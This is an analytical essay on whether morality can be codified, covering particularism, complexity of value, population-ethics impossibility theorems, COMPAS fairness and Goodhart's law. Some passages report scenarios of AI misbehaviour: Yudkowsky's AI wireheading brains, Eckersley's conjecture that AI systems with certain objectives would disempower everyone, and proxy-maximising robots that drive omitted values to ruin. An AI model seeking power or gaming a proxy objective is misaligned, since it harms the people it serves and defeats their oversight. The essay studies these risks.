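McKeever and Ridge also give a positive argument for principles. They think that a wise person can reliably judge new cases, and that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations, and of conditions that cancel or strengthen them, worked in regular ways. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue similarly that we could not use moral words rationally if the acts they described had no pattern in common. Furlan replies that the pattern may be only a trend with exceptions, just as crows are generally black but occasionally white. Other critics doubt that wise people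 are as reliable in unfamiliar cases as McKeever and Ridge assume. It seems likely that moral judgements follow some pattern, since otherwise nobody could learn to make them. But people may be unable to write that pattern down, just as very few could write down how they recognise faces.

### Adding clauses to a principle

Suppose a drafter starts with "keep your promises" and a critic points out that a hired killer shouldn't keep his. The drafter adds "unless you promised to do something immoral". The critic then mentions a promise made at gunpoint, so the drafter adds "or somebody forced you to promise". Dancy says that this exchange has "no obvious stopping point", although he allows that critics may eventually run out of counterexamples.

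He also objects that the longer principle describes only a set of conditions that guarantee there is a reason, not the reason itself. Tom's promise to feed his neighbour's cat is a reason to feed it, but the fact that nobody coerced him is not. This is a fair point about what reasons are, but it shouldn't trouble a drafter, who only wants conditions that guarantee there is a reason.

Medical ethics has tried this method on a large scale. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the field's most influential textbook around four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In the early editions they told readers to balance the principles when they conflicted. Critics found balancing arbitrary, and Beauchamp and Childress later adopted the philosopher Henry Richardson's method of specifying principles. This means adding clauses that say who should do what, when, how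 and to whom, so that any act that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. For example, "respect autonomy" might become a rule to follow the advance directives (written instructions about future treatment) of patients who are no longer competent to decide.

Adding clauses to a principle can also remove a conflict between principles. When a woman refuses a blood transfusion she needs, the principle of doing good conflicts with respect for her autonomy. If her doctors narrow the principle of doing good to "do good to patients who have not competently refused", it no longer applies to her, and they should respect her refusal.

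But they could have narrowed the other principle to "respect a patient's refusal unless it would kill her", which also removes the conflict but has the opposite result. Furlan makes this kind of objection when he says that the method depends on earlier decisions about which principle has priority. He also thinks Richardson makes incompatible demands by wanting a specified principle both to keep the original's content and to change it. The transfusion example suggests that a principle can do some of each, since the narrowed version still protects most patients but no longer covers a few. Choosing which patients it stops covering is the moral decision, and the method doesn't determine that choice.

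Furlan's broader complaint is that the process never ends. Detailed rules conflict, so drafters need more rules to settle the conflicts, and still more for applying those. He compares the result to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. A principle that listed every condition that might defeat it could run to many pages, and it would be hard to teach or use to explain why an act was wrong. He would rather cultivate good judgement. Beauchamp and Childress accept that the process has to stop somewhere and that some dilemmas may have no solution.

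A moral code as long as the tax code would be useless to a nurse on a night shift, but that doesn't make it impossible. The tax code exists, and millions of people work out what they owe under it every year. Furlan argues separately that a complete code is impossible because the facts about a situation can combine in infinitely many ways, and a finite principle can't cover them all. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "add 2" does for numbers. Whether a finite code could cover every moral case depends on how irregular the right verdicts are.

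### How long is the shortest code?

Computer scientists have a measure of irregularity. The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

*K(x)* = the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*

A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them. The even numbers go on for ever, but a very short program can generate them.

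The claim that ethics is not codifiable could mean that no finite program produces the correct verdict on every possible moral case, or only that the shortest such program is too long for anybody to write. Philosophers often fail to distinguish these claims. *Can Morality Be Codified* defends a version of the first, stronger claim, that no true and coherent set of principles codifies morality, even one that nobody could discover.

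Hardly anyone denies that a correct table of verdicts exists in the abstract. As McKeever and Ridge explain, both sides typically accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so an endless table could list every possible situation with its correct verdict. Both sides also agree that the table would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

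A person's brain is finite, so if it follows laws that a computer can simulate, a finite program containing a complete description of it could reproduce his verdicts, including those that come from prejudice or a bad mood. McDowell could accept this and still deny that any program captures what makes the good verdicts right. His prediction about cases that "inevitably turn up" is most plausible if he means codes that people could write down and apply, which are the only ones that matter to someone drafting a specification.

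In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an adequate ethical code would have to be very long. He imagines programmers who want to build an AI that does the right thing without learning anything more from people after it is finished. He says its goals would have to contain a lot of information because people value many things that don't reduce to one another. He quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. Some of these promote others. Freedom, for example, often makes people happier. But Yudkowsky objects that a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would look for a better way to produce it than freedom, and could fill the universe with brains set to maximum happiness.

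He also imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmer rules this out, so the AI suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something nobody could have worked out from the earlier ones.

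Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less. So fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³, can be shortened by even ten bytes. We could be almost certain that no short principle generates human values if they had been picked at random from all possible strings, but they weren't, and plenty of long lists have short explanations. For example, a few equations now generate the long tables of planetary positions that astronomers once kept. The counting argument therefore applies only if there is some reason to think that human values are more like random strings than like those tables.

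### A thousand drives

Yudkowsky offers such a reason in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genetic variants by having offspring and helping relatives. But no animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Instead, brains evolved to reward things that were usually followed by reproduction, such as eating sweet and fatty food, having sex, gaining allies and finding out the truth. People inherited many of these drives and now pursue these things for their own sake, for example by having sex even when they use contraception.

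If this account is right, one simple standard produced many separate drives, and nothing in the process would have made them tidy. The account explains well why people want so many different things, but its implications for values are less clear. People who crave sugar often wish they didn't, for example, and few people think every evolved drive belongs in a moral code.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI and ethics, makes this objection. He suggests that our real values may be those we would endorse after careful thought, rather than those that happen to move us now. Much of what evolution gave us may be mere behaviour that we would discard after such thought. Dai gets bored, for example, but he sees no clear reason to turn this into a preference about the future, and he sometimes wishes he didn't get bored so easily. He claims only that evolution gives no particular reason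 to expect our real values to be complex, not that reflection would leave us with simple ones.

Defenders of complexity reply that some desires make people unwilling to give them up. A mother who loves her children won't want to reflect her way out of loving them. But beliefs can have the same effect, and this is no reason to think they are true. A better reply is that even the theories we call simple need more detail than they seem to. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure still has to decide what counts as pleasure in an unfamiliar kind of mind, whether two identical minds count twice, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether to maximise the total or the average. Utilitarians have worked on such questions for decades without producing a theory precise enough for a programmer to use. Dai answers that until recently they had little reason to try to be that precise, and that filling in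 the details of one theory may be much easier than listing every human drive.

Reflection would probably remove some of our drives, though we don't know how many. It might remove different ones from different people. Dai thinks that someone who feels that morality should be simple could end up with simple values, while someone who distrusts simplicity might keep nearly everything.

### Ethics without a finished theory

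Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a degree in philosophy, proposes a third possibility, which he calls moral indefinability. He thinks no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as we would like. Unlike McDowell, he accepts that drafters can always remove a contradiction by adding an exception, but he thinks the result will eventually stop looking like a theory anyone has reason to believe.

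Most people think that killing children is terrible but that choosing not to have children is fine, even if both choices lead to roughly the same population. Many also think that human extinction would be terrible whether everyone died or people stopped having babies. A drafter could keep all these judgements by using one set of principles when fewer than a million lives are at stake and another set above that number, but nobody could explain why the line belongs at a million rather than two million.

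Ngo's explanation is that moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small groups. They came from many different pressures, some of which pulled in opposite directions, and nobody had to apply them to the whole future of humanity. He adds that many moral concepts have open texture, as "vehicle" and "cat" do, which means that their definitions don't settle every possible case. He therefore expects that we will have to accept a theory that sometimes leaves the scope of its principles unspecified, vague or arbitrary. He also doubts that we could settle the hard questions, as some people hope, by asking what idealised versions of ourselves would think, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they might lead to very different beliefs.

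Ngo is only moderately confident in the details, and he takes seriously the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that secular ethics is young and may still make a lot of progress. His examples show that several attractive judgements are hard to combine, but people have sometimes given up judgements that once seemed obvious. He thinks the dispute depends partly on whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. If they are more like tastes, there is less reason to expect a short, principled theory of ethics, just as nobody expects a theory like that to explain exactly which foods a person enjoys.

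### What happens to the patches?

These positions make different predictions about a drafter who keeps adding patches to a moral code.

| Position | What the drafter should expect |
|---|---|
| No usable code exists (McDowell, Dancy) | New bad verdicts keep turning up, however long the code gets |
| The code is finite but very long (Yudkowsky) | Bad verdicts become rare, but only after an enormous number of patches |
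| A short theory is correct (a possibility that Dai leaves open) | After revising some judgements, the drafter can delete most of the patches |
| No theory is both acceptable and principled (Ngo) | Patches can fix any known case but look more and more arbitrary |

A drafter's records would not easily show which prediction was right. Suppose one code needs 100 patches in its first year, then half as many each year as the year before. It will never need more than 200 in total. Another code needs 100 patches in the first year, 100 ÷ 2 in the second, 100 ÷ 3 in the third, and so on. The two records are identical for two years, and both show fewer patches every year. But the second code needs about 293 patches in its first ten years and 519 in its first hundred, and the total has no upper limit. Patches may also become rarer only because the drafter has run out of ideas for new cases. So a falling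 number of patches is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the work will end.

For most drafters, it makes little practical difference whether the code is endless or just far too long to write. Either way, they will have to stop while it still gives some wrong verdicts, and somebody will have to deal with those. The possibility of a short theory matters more, because it changes what a drafter should do when the code conflicts with a firm judgement. If McDowell or Yudkowsky is right, he should usually trust the judgement and add a patch. If a short theory is correct, he should sometimes give up the judgement instead, like the father who realised that he was underpaying his daughter. But a drafter who always gives up the judgement will never see a reason to add another patch, even if his theory is wrong.

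## Can any consistent formula satisfy all our firm judgements?

A drafter can resolve some conflicts between firm judgements by adding an exception. The clinic that told its staff both to keep secrets and to warn people in danger could do this, and so could an AI developer whose written principles for its models clash in a particular case. But some sets of firm judgements contradict each other, so every consistent formula must go against at least one of them, however much the drafter patches it. The best-studied examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

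### Total and average welfare

Suppose we score the welfare of a whole life on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 is barely worth living and 100 is excellent. The obvious criterion is to add up everyone's welfare and call the outcome with the larger total better. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion, and ten trillion people at 1 have a total of 10 trillion. The criterion therefore ranks the second outcome higher, although every life in it is barely worth living.

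Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), paraphrases Parfit as saying that people in the larger population might spend their days working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion, because an average of 100 is higher than an average of 1. But it fails when we use it to decide whom to add to a population.

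| Added to 10 billion people at 100 | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| 1 billion people at +10 | 1,010 billion | 91.8 |
| 100 million people at −10 | 999 billion | 98.9 |

The people at −10 have lives that are bad for them, while the people at +10 have lives worth living. Adding the people at −10 still gives a higher average than adding the people at +10, because there are fewer of them to lower it. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit described a worse case, in which tyrants torture nearly everyone but would hurt any new children slightly less. Having those children would raise the average.

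Several people have tried to combine the two criteria. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. In one version, that number is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three. If one person has a welfare of 100, adding someone at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a score of about 94, while adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a score of about 92. So Ng's formula also ranks adding the one bad life above adding the two at +1.

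The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson instead subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. If the amount is 20, eight new people at +10 count for −80 and one new person at −50 counts for −70, so the formula ranks adding the one who suffers above adding the eight. The philosopher Theodore Sider discussed a formula that avoids this by giving the best-off person full weight and each person below her a smaller weight. Suppose each weight is half the one before. Two people at 50 then score 50 + 25 = 75, but one at 60 and one at 35 score 60 + 17.5 = 77.5, although the second pair has less welfare in total and shares it less equally. For this sort of reason, Sider didn't endorse the formula, but he thought an acceptable compromise was perhaps "just around the bend".

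### Four conditions that clash

Arrhenius has since proved a series of theorems to the effect that there is no such theory to find. One of the simplest appears, in a short form, in Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. In plain words, its conditions are:

- If everyone in one population has the same welfare, and everyone in another population of the same size has the same higher welfare, the second population is better.
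- If we make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
- If some people are well off and a large enough number are worse off, it is at least as good for all of them to have the same welfare, at any given level in between.
- Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.

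The theorem also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive. The clash appears if we start with 10 billion people at 100 and change the outcome three times.

| Outcome | Compared with the outcome above |
|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | |
| 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | At least as good: everyone gains, and the new lives are worth living |
| 1 trillion at 2 | At least as good: the total is the same, and everyone has an equal share |
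| 1 trillion at 3 | Better: everyone gains |

By transitivity, a trillion people at 3 are better than 10 billion at 100. If someone wants a larger crowd at the bottom before agreeing to equalise, we can add as many people as he likes. The same argument works starting from any number of excellent lives, so the fourth condition fails.

A committee that checked these four carefully written conditions one at a time would probably approve them all. It would find the contradiction only if someone happened to put the steps in this order.

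### Two ways for a prediction to be fair

Courts in the United States have run into a similar conflict, though this one depends on facts about the people involved. Some courts use COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had classed black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that "high risk" meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend.

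Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people classed as high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program classes as high risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it classes as low risk.

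The identity follows from counting the flags. The program correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag it raises (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the fraction who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. Suppose a program has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
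| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders classed as high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders classed as high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B. We could equalize the false positive rates by raising group B's to 20%, but then half of the people flagged in group B would not have reoffended, compared with a fifth in group A. Or we could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the program would miss 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never produces false positives.

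Chouldechova used ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, these base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap. This explains the difference ProPublica found, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. If the police catch black reoffenders more often than white ones, for example, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing.

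"The label should mean the same for everyone" and "harmless people should have the same risk of being labelled" both sound like complete definitions of fairness. Someone who had thought of only one would have had little reason to look for another. Researchers compared the two closely only after the dispute over COMPAS, and Chouldechova reports that two other groups reached similar results around the same time.

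The identity doesn't determine which measure to give up, but the use of the score may. If judges detain people with high scores, false positives put harmless people in jail, which is a strong reason to make false positive rates equal across groups. If a probation service uses the same scores to offer extra help, people wrongly given low scores have more reason to complain. Chouldechova accordingly treats fairness as a social and ethical concept that no statistic defines. No single measure of fairness suits every purpose, but a court that has to set one policy can still make a reasonable choice.

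### Should an AI system have one utility function?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley uses results like these to argue against giving a single utility function to an AI system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. His examples include weapons and systems that allocate medical care, and he thinks the same argument applies to a rigid bureaucracy. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it has to violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. Learning the function from people doesn't help. Asked about each step from 10 billion excellent lives to a trillion poor ones, people may well approve every step but reject the result, and no single ranking fits those answers.

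Eckersley proposes building in uncertainty instead. One way is to use a partial ordering, which allows two outcomes to be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He proves that making one pair incomparable is never enough to escape a theorem of this kind. Suppose we accept all three steps in the argument above and call only the first and last outcomes incomparable. This is a contradiction, because the three steps imply that the last outcome is better. We also have to give up a step, perhaps by calling 10 billion people at 100 incomparable with the larger, unequal population.

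The other way is to give each comparison a probability. The argument combines three steps with the judgement that the first outcome is at least as good as the last. At least one of these four judgements must be wrong, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must have a chance of 25% or more. In general, if *n* + 1 judgements form a circle like this, at least one has a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) or more of being wrong.

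This bound allows a system to be nearly certain that one of the judgements is wrong. A system that spreads its doubt evenly will be 75% sure of each judgement. But if it is 99% sure of each of the three steps, their chances of being wrong add up to only 3%, so it must be at least 97% sure that the fourth judgement is wrong. Such a system has nearly accepted the repugnant conclusion, and it would act almost as if it were certain of it, even though its objective is described as "uncertain".

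A system that can't determine which action is best also has to do something. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, searching for a better action and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. For systems that use probabilities, he also suggests taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise asking a person. This is sensible where somebody competent has time to answer. But an ambulance dispatcher's program can't wait while people deliberate, and doing nothing is also a choice that affects its patients.

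Treating incomparable options as equally acceptable can also leave someone clearly worse off. Consider a woman who can't compare a career in nursing with one as a violinist, and still can't if the nursing salary is cut by £1,000. If she treats the jobs as interchangeable, she may swap nursing for the violin and then the violin for nursing at the lower salary, ending up in the same job for £1,000 less. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, and an AI system would need some similar safeguard.

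### What the theorems leave open

Eckersley's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems alone. Total welfare is a consistent utility function that violates one of the four conditions, and if that condition is false, violating it is no defect. The theorem shows that every utility function will give some verdict that many people firmly reject, but not that every utility function is wrong. Eckersley acknowledges this, and replies that it would be irresponsible to build in one answer while experts disagree so much. That is a good reason for caution, but it depends on the disagreement, and would apply just as well if the conditions were consistent and people still disagreed about them.

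Partial orderings don't satisfy the conditions either. The theorem in Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) doesn't assume that all populations are comparable. Its conditions require one outcome to be at least as good as another, and an ordering that can't compare the two fails to meet them. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction" rather than violation. In practice, his proposal replaces some wrong verdicts with no verdict. That is still a failure, but a less dangerous one if a person can step in.

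The case for incomparability is stronger if more than one thing matters. Arrhenius finds it plausible, for instance, that we sometimes can't weigh a gain in welfare against a loss of liberty. He is more doubtful where only welfare counts and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, because it is then unclear why 10 billion excellent lives should be incomparable with a larger number of poor ones. The philosopher John Broome offers one answer: it is vague, he thinks, how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. On this view, many additions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

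Eckersley ends by conjecturing that powerful AI systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower everyone else, and that systems with uncertain objectives won't, unless others threaten a wide range of those objectives. He compares the systems with certain objectives to totalitarian movements, which were often sure they were right. He offers no proof, and one reason to doubt the second conjecture is that money and influence are useful for almost any purpose, so a system with uncertain objectives could still seek a great deal of both.

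### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers accept the argument for the repugnant conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) presents nearly the same steps as a proof of that conclusion. To defend the step that adds people, Huemer argues that everyone who would exist in either outcome has a selfish reason to favour it. The original people each gain a point, and the new people get lives worth living. The step that equalises welfare would make things worse only if equality were bad in itself, which almost nobody believes.

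Huemer also explains why the conclusion might seem repugnant even if it is true. When we compare the two populations, we tend to imagine living in each and choose the one where we would be happier, which ignores how many people get to live. We are also bad at grasping large numbers, so we imagine a trillion people much as we imagine a billion. He recommends giving up an intuition if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared ones, if there is a plausible explanation of how it might mislead us, and if several independent arguments count against it. He thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion meets all three conditions.

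This is more principled than calling every awkward judgement noise, as a drafter with a bad formula might. It has also won some support. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement signed by 29 researchers, says that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion. The signatories did not all accept the conclusion, and they disagreed about the reasons. The statement also notes that Parfit, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

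However, anyone who accepts the conclusion because total welfare implies it must also accept something worse. Adding a billion people in agony, at −100 each, to the 10 trillion people at 1 still leaves a total of 9.9 trillion, so this outcome also ranks above 10 billion excellent lives. Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion. Huemer's explanations fit it less well, because the objection to a billion people in agony doesn't come merely from imagining a dull life.

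Arrhenius designed his 2011 theorem for people who accept the repugnant conclusion but want to avoid verdicts of this worse kind. Thomas found a mistake in the proof. The repaired version gives a slightly weaker result, which Thomas thinks is almost as repugnant.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects a different assumption that most of Arrhenius's theorems require, which is that enough happiness for some people can make up for the suffering of others. Someone who agrees with him can reject those theorems without paradox. But she would find it hard to defend creating billions of excellent lives if one other person would have a life slightly worse than no life at all.

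### Giving up something else

Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a formula that avoids both conclusions and still meets several standard conditions, including that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. The formula adds two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed limit, and the second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

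The geometric mean makes the formula extremely sensitive to one person. If we set the limit at 1, then 10 billion people at 100 score about 101. Adding one person at 0, whose life is neither good nor bad for her, lowers the score to about 1. No improvement in the other 10 billion lives could make up for adding her. His definition allows a version in which total welfare *T* contributes *T* ÷ (1 + *T*) when *T* is positive. In that version, a lone person at welfare 1 scores 1.5, more than the 10 billion people with her included. Sakamoto doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he proves that the impossibility returns if we require that large enough gains to others can outweigh such an addition. His formula is a good example of apparent coverage, since it passes every test on his list but fails badly on a case just outside it.

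We could also deny that welfare changes in small steps. Thomas notes that the condition about equalising is more plausible if a series of tiny differences, each worth about a gram of chocolate, connects an excellent life to a poor one. If some steps are vastly more important than others, we can say that no number of poor lives is worth one excellent life. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, accepts that this answers the original theorems, but argues that similar ones apply to choices with uncertain results, as all real choices have. Taken strictly, a view like this might require us to give up a trillion modestly good lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of one more excellent life.

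A few philosophers would rather give up transitivity, which lets them say that each step is an improvement even though the last outcome is worse than the first. Huemer replies with the old argument that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and so on until his money runs out. Arrhenius adds that we can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without mentioning transitivity. The result is then a situation in which every available choice is wrong, rather than a contradiction.

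### Populations that could exist

These theorems may matter less to someone who wants a criterion for real decisions. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) point out that the theorems allow populations of any size, while there is a limit to how many people any policy will ever affect. They suggest 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe, as a generous limit. A formula can rank populations by total welfare up to that limit and leave open how larger ones rank. It then doesn't imply the repugnant conclusion, that every excellent population is worse than some enormous one whose members have lives barely worth living.

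But 10 trillion is far below the limit of 10⁸⁰, so the formula still ranks 10 trillion people at welfare 1 above 10 billion at welfare 100. Anyone who found that ranking repugnant before will find it just as repugnant now.

The same paper more usefully suggests looking for policies that all the rival theories support. Suppose a poor country spends more on educating young women. Their lives improve, and they have fewer children, which counts as a loss of total welfare. If slower climate change then allows more good lives in later centuries than the country loses in this one, the policy raises both total and average welfare. Arrhenius and colleagues assume these effects with more confidence than social science could justify, but an official could reasonably look for such policies without waiting for philosophers to agree. She would find fewer of them for animals. When conditions in a forest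 improve, the number of animals may rise while their average welfare stays much the same, so the total and average criteria could give sharply different answers about whether to protect the forest.

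## Why does pursuing a nearly right criterion make it fail badly?

An official who looks for policies that every rival theory supports is using those theories to judge existing proposals. A criterion that is wrong about a few cases may serve her well, since she will rarely meet those cases. It is much more dangerous if a person or a machine searches for whatever scores highest on it.

Suppose a town has 1,000 possible plans for its buses. A criterion scores 990 of them correctly, from 0 to 100, but gives the other ten, which would be disastrous, a score of 200. A councillor who looks up the score of a random plan has a 1% chance of seeing a wrong score. A program that picks the plan with the highest score chooses a disaster every time. If all the plans matter equally, the criterion's actual coverage is 99% for the councillor and zero for the program. Oregon's first formula did little harm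 partly because the commissioners read its ranking before anybody acted on it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Most criteria rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about proxies, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". IBM, for example, once paid its programmers for each line of code. Longer programs may well have meant more work before that, but afterwards programmers could earn more by padding their code.

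Maximising a proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it, even if the proxy is right on average. Suppose a company has ten options. Five would each earn $10, and its estimates of these have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and its estimates of these have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the company picks the option with the highest estimate, it will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five rougher estimates usually lands well above $10. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the company considers more options, because the largest overestimate tends to grow.

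Maximising a proxy does not always do harm. If test scores and ability follow a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution and tend to rise together, an employer who hires the top scorer will probably get someone very able, though less exceptional than the score suggests. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm.

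### A school with 100 hours

Pursuing a proxy can help at first and do damage later. For example, suppose a school can teach for up to 100 hours a week, divided between examined subjects (*x*) and everything else (*y*), such as music and sport. The true value of its timetable is ln *x* + ln *y*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by about 0.7 each time the hours double, so an extra hour adds more value to whichever group has fewer hours. The school board measures only *x* and tells the head to raise it as far as she can.

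| Examined subjects (*x*) | Everything else (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 94.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

The school starts with 40 idle hours. While the head fills these, *x* rises and nothing else suffers. Once the school reaches 50 hours of each, she can raise *x* only by taking hours from music and sport. Near the end, each time she divides *y* by 100, the value falls by another 4.6 while *x* hardly changes, so the loss has no limit.

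A head who knew the true value would also have raised *x* from 10 to 50, but would then have stopped. Until that point the two heads would have identical records, so the board could not tell from its excellent results whether its criterion was complete. The true value then starts to fall, but it stays above its starting level until *x* reaches 94.7, when 94% of the possible increase in *x* has already happened. A board that kept comparing the school with how it was before the reform would have approved of nearly the whole increase.

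### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is fairly general. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility *U* is continuous and rises with each of them. A constraint *C(s)* ≤ 0 determines which states *s* are possible. *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute always leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

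Their first result is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this freed to raise the proxy, so the world would still be changing.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem states when it is. Suppose that for every level of utility *u*, however low, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or unacceptable. Then for any *u*, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the robot will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below. If the set is not compact for some *u*, the guarantee fails.

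The proof of the guarantee starts with the acceptable states, those with utility of at least *u*. Compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources, and spending them on the proxy raises the score above that of any acceptable state. A robot that keeps raising the proxy score must therefore eventually push utility below *u*.

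The school fits this model if we measure each attribute by the logarithm of its hours. We can change one assumption at a time to see how much the result depends on each.

| Change to the school | Where the head stops (*x*, *y*) | Value at the start | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires 20 hours of other subjects | 80, 20 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| True value is √*x* + √*y* | 100, 0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
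| True value is *x* + *y* | 100, 0 | 60 | 100 |
| The head gives up early | 90, 10 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The legal minimum raises the floor on *y*, and with square roots even a floor of zero is not very bad. If value is simply the sum, the board loses nothing however often it swaps an hour of music for an hour of maths, and the compactness condition fails. The head who gives up early does not maximise completely. The assumption that cutting *y* always leaves room for more *x* may also be false in real schools. If pupils learn more maths when they also play sport, a head who wants good exam results has a reason to keep some sport.

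So the theorem explains why pursuing an incomplete criterion can lead to ruin without any malice or stupidity, though it does not imply that every incomplete criterion will. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content and has four aims: advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and the well-being of its community. When the sum of their squares is limited, maximising any two of the four eventually makes things worse overall. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions a related 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of an AI system's reward makes it possible to raise the expected proxy while lowering the expected true value.

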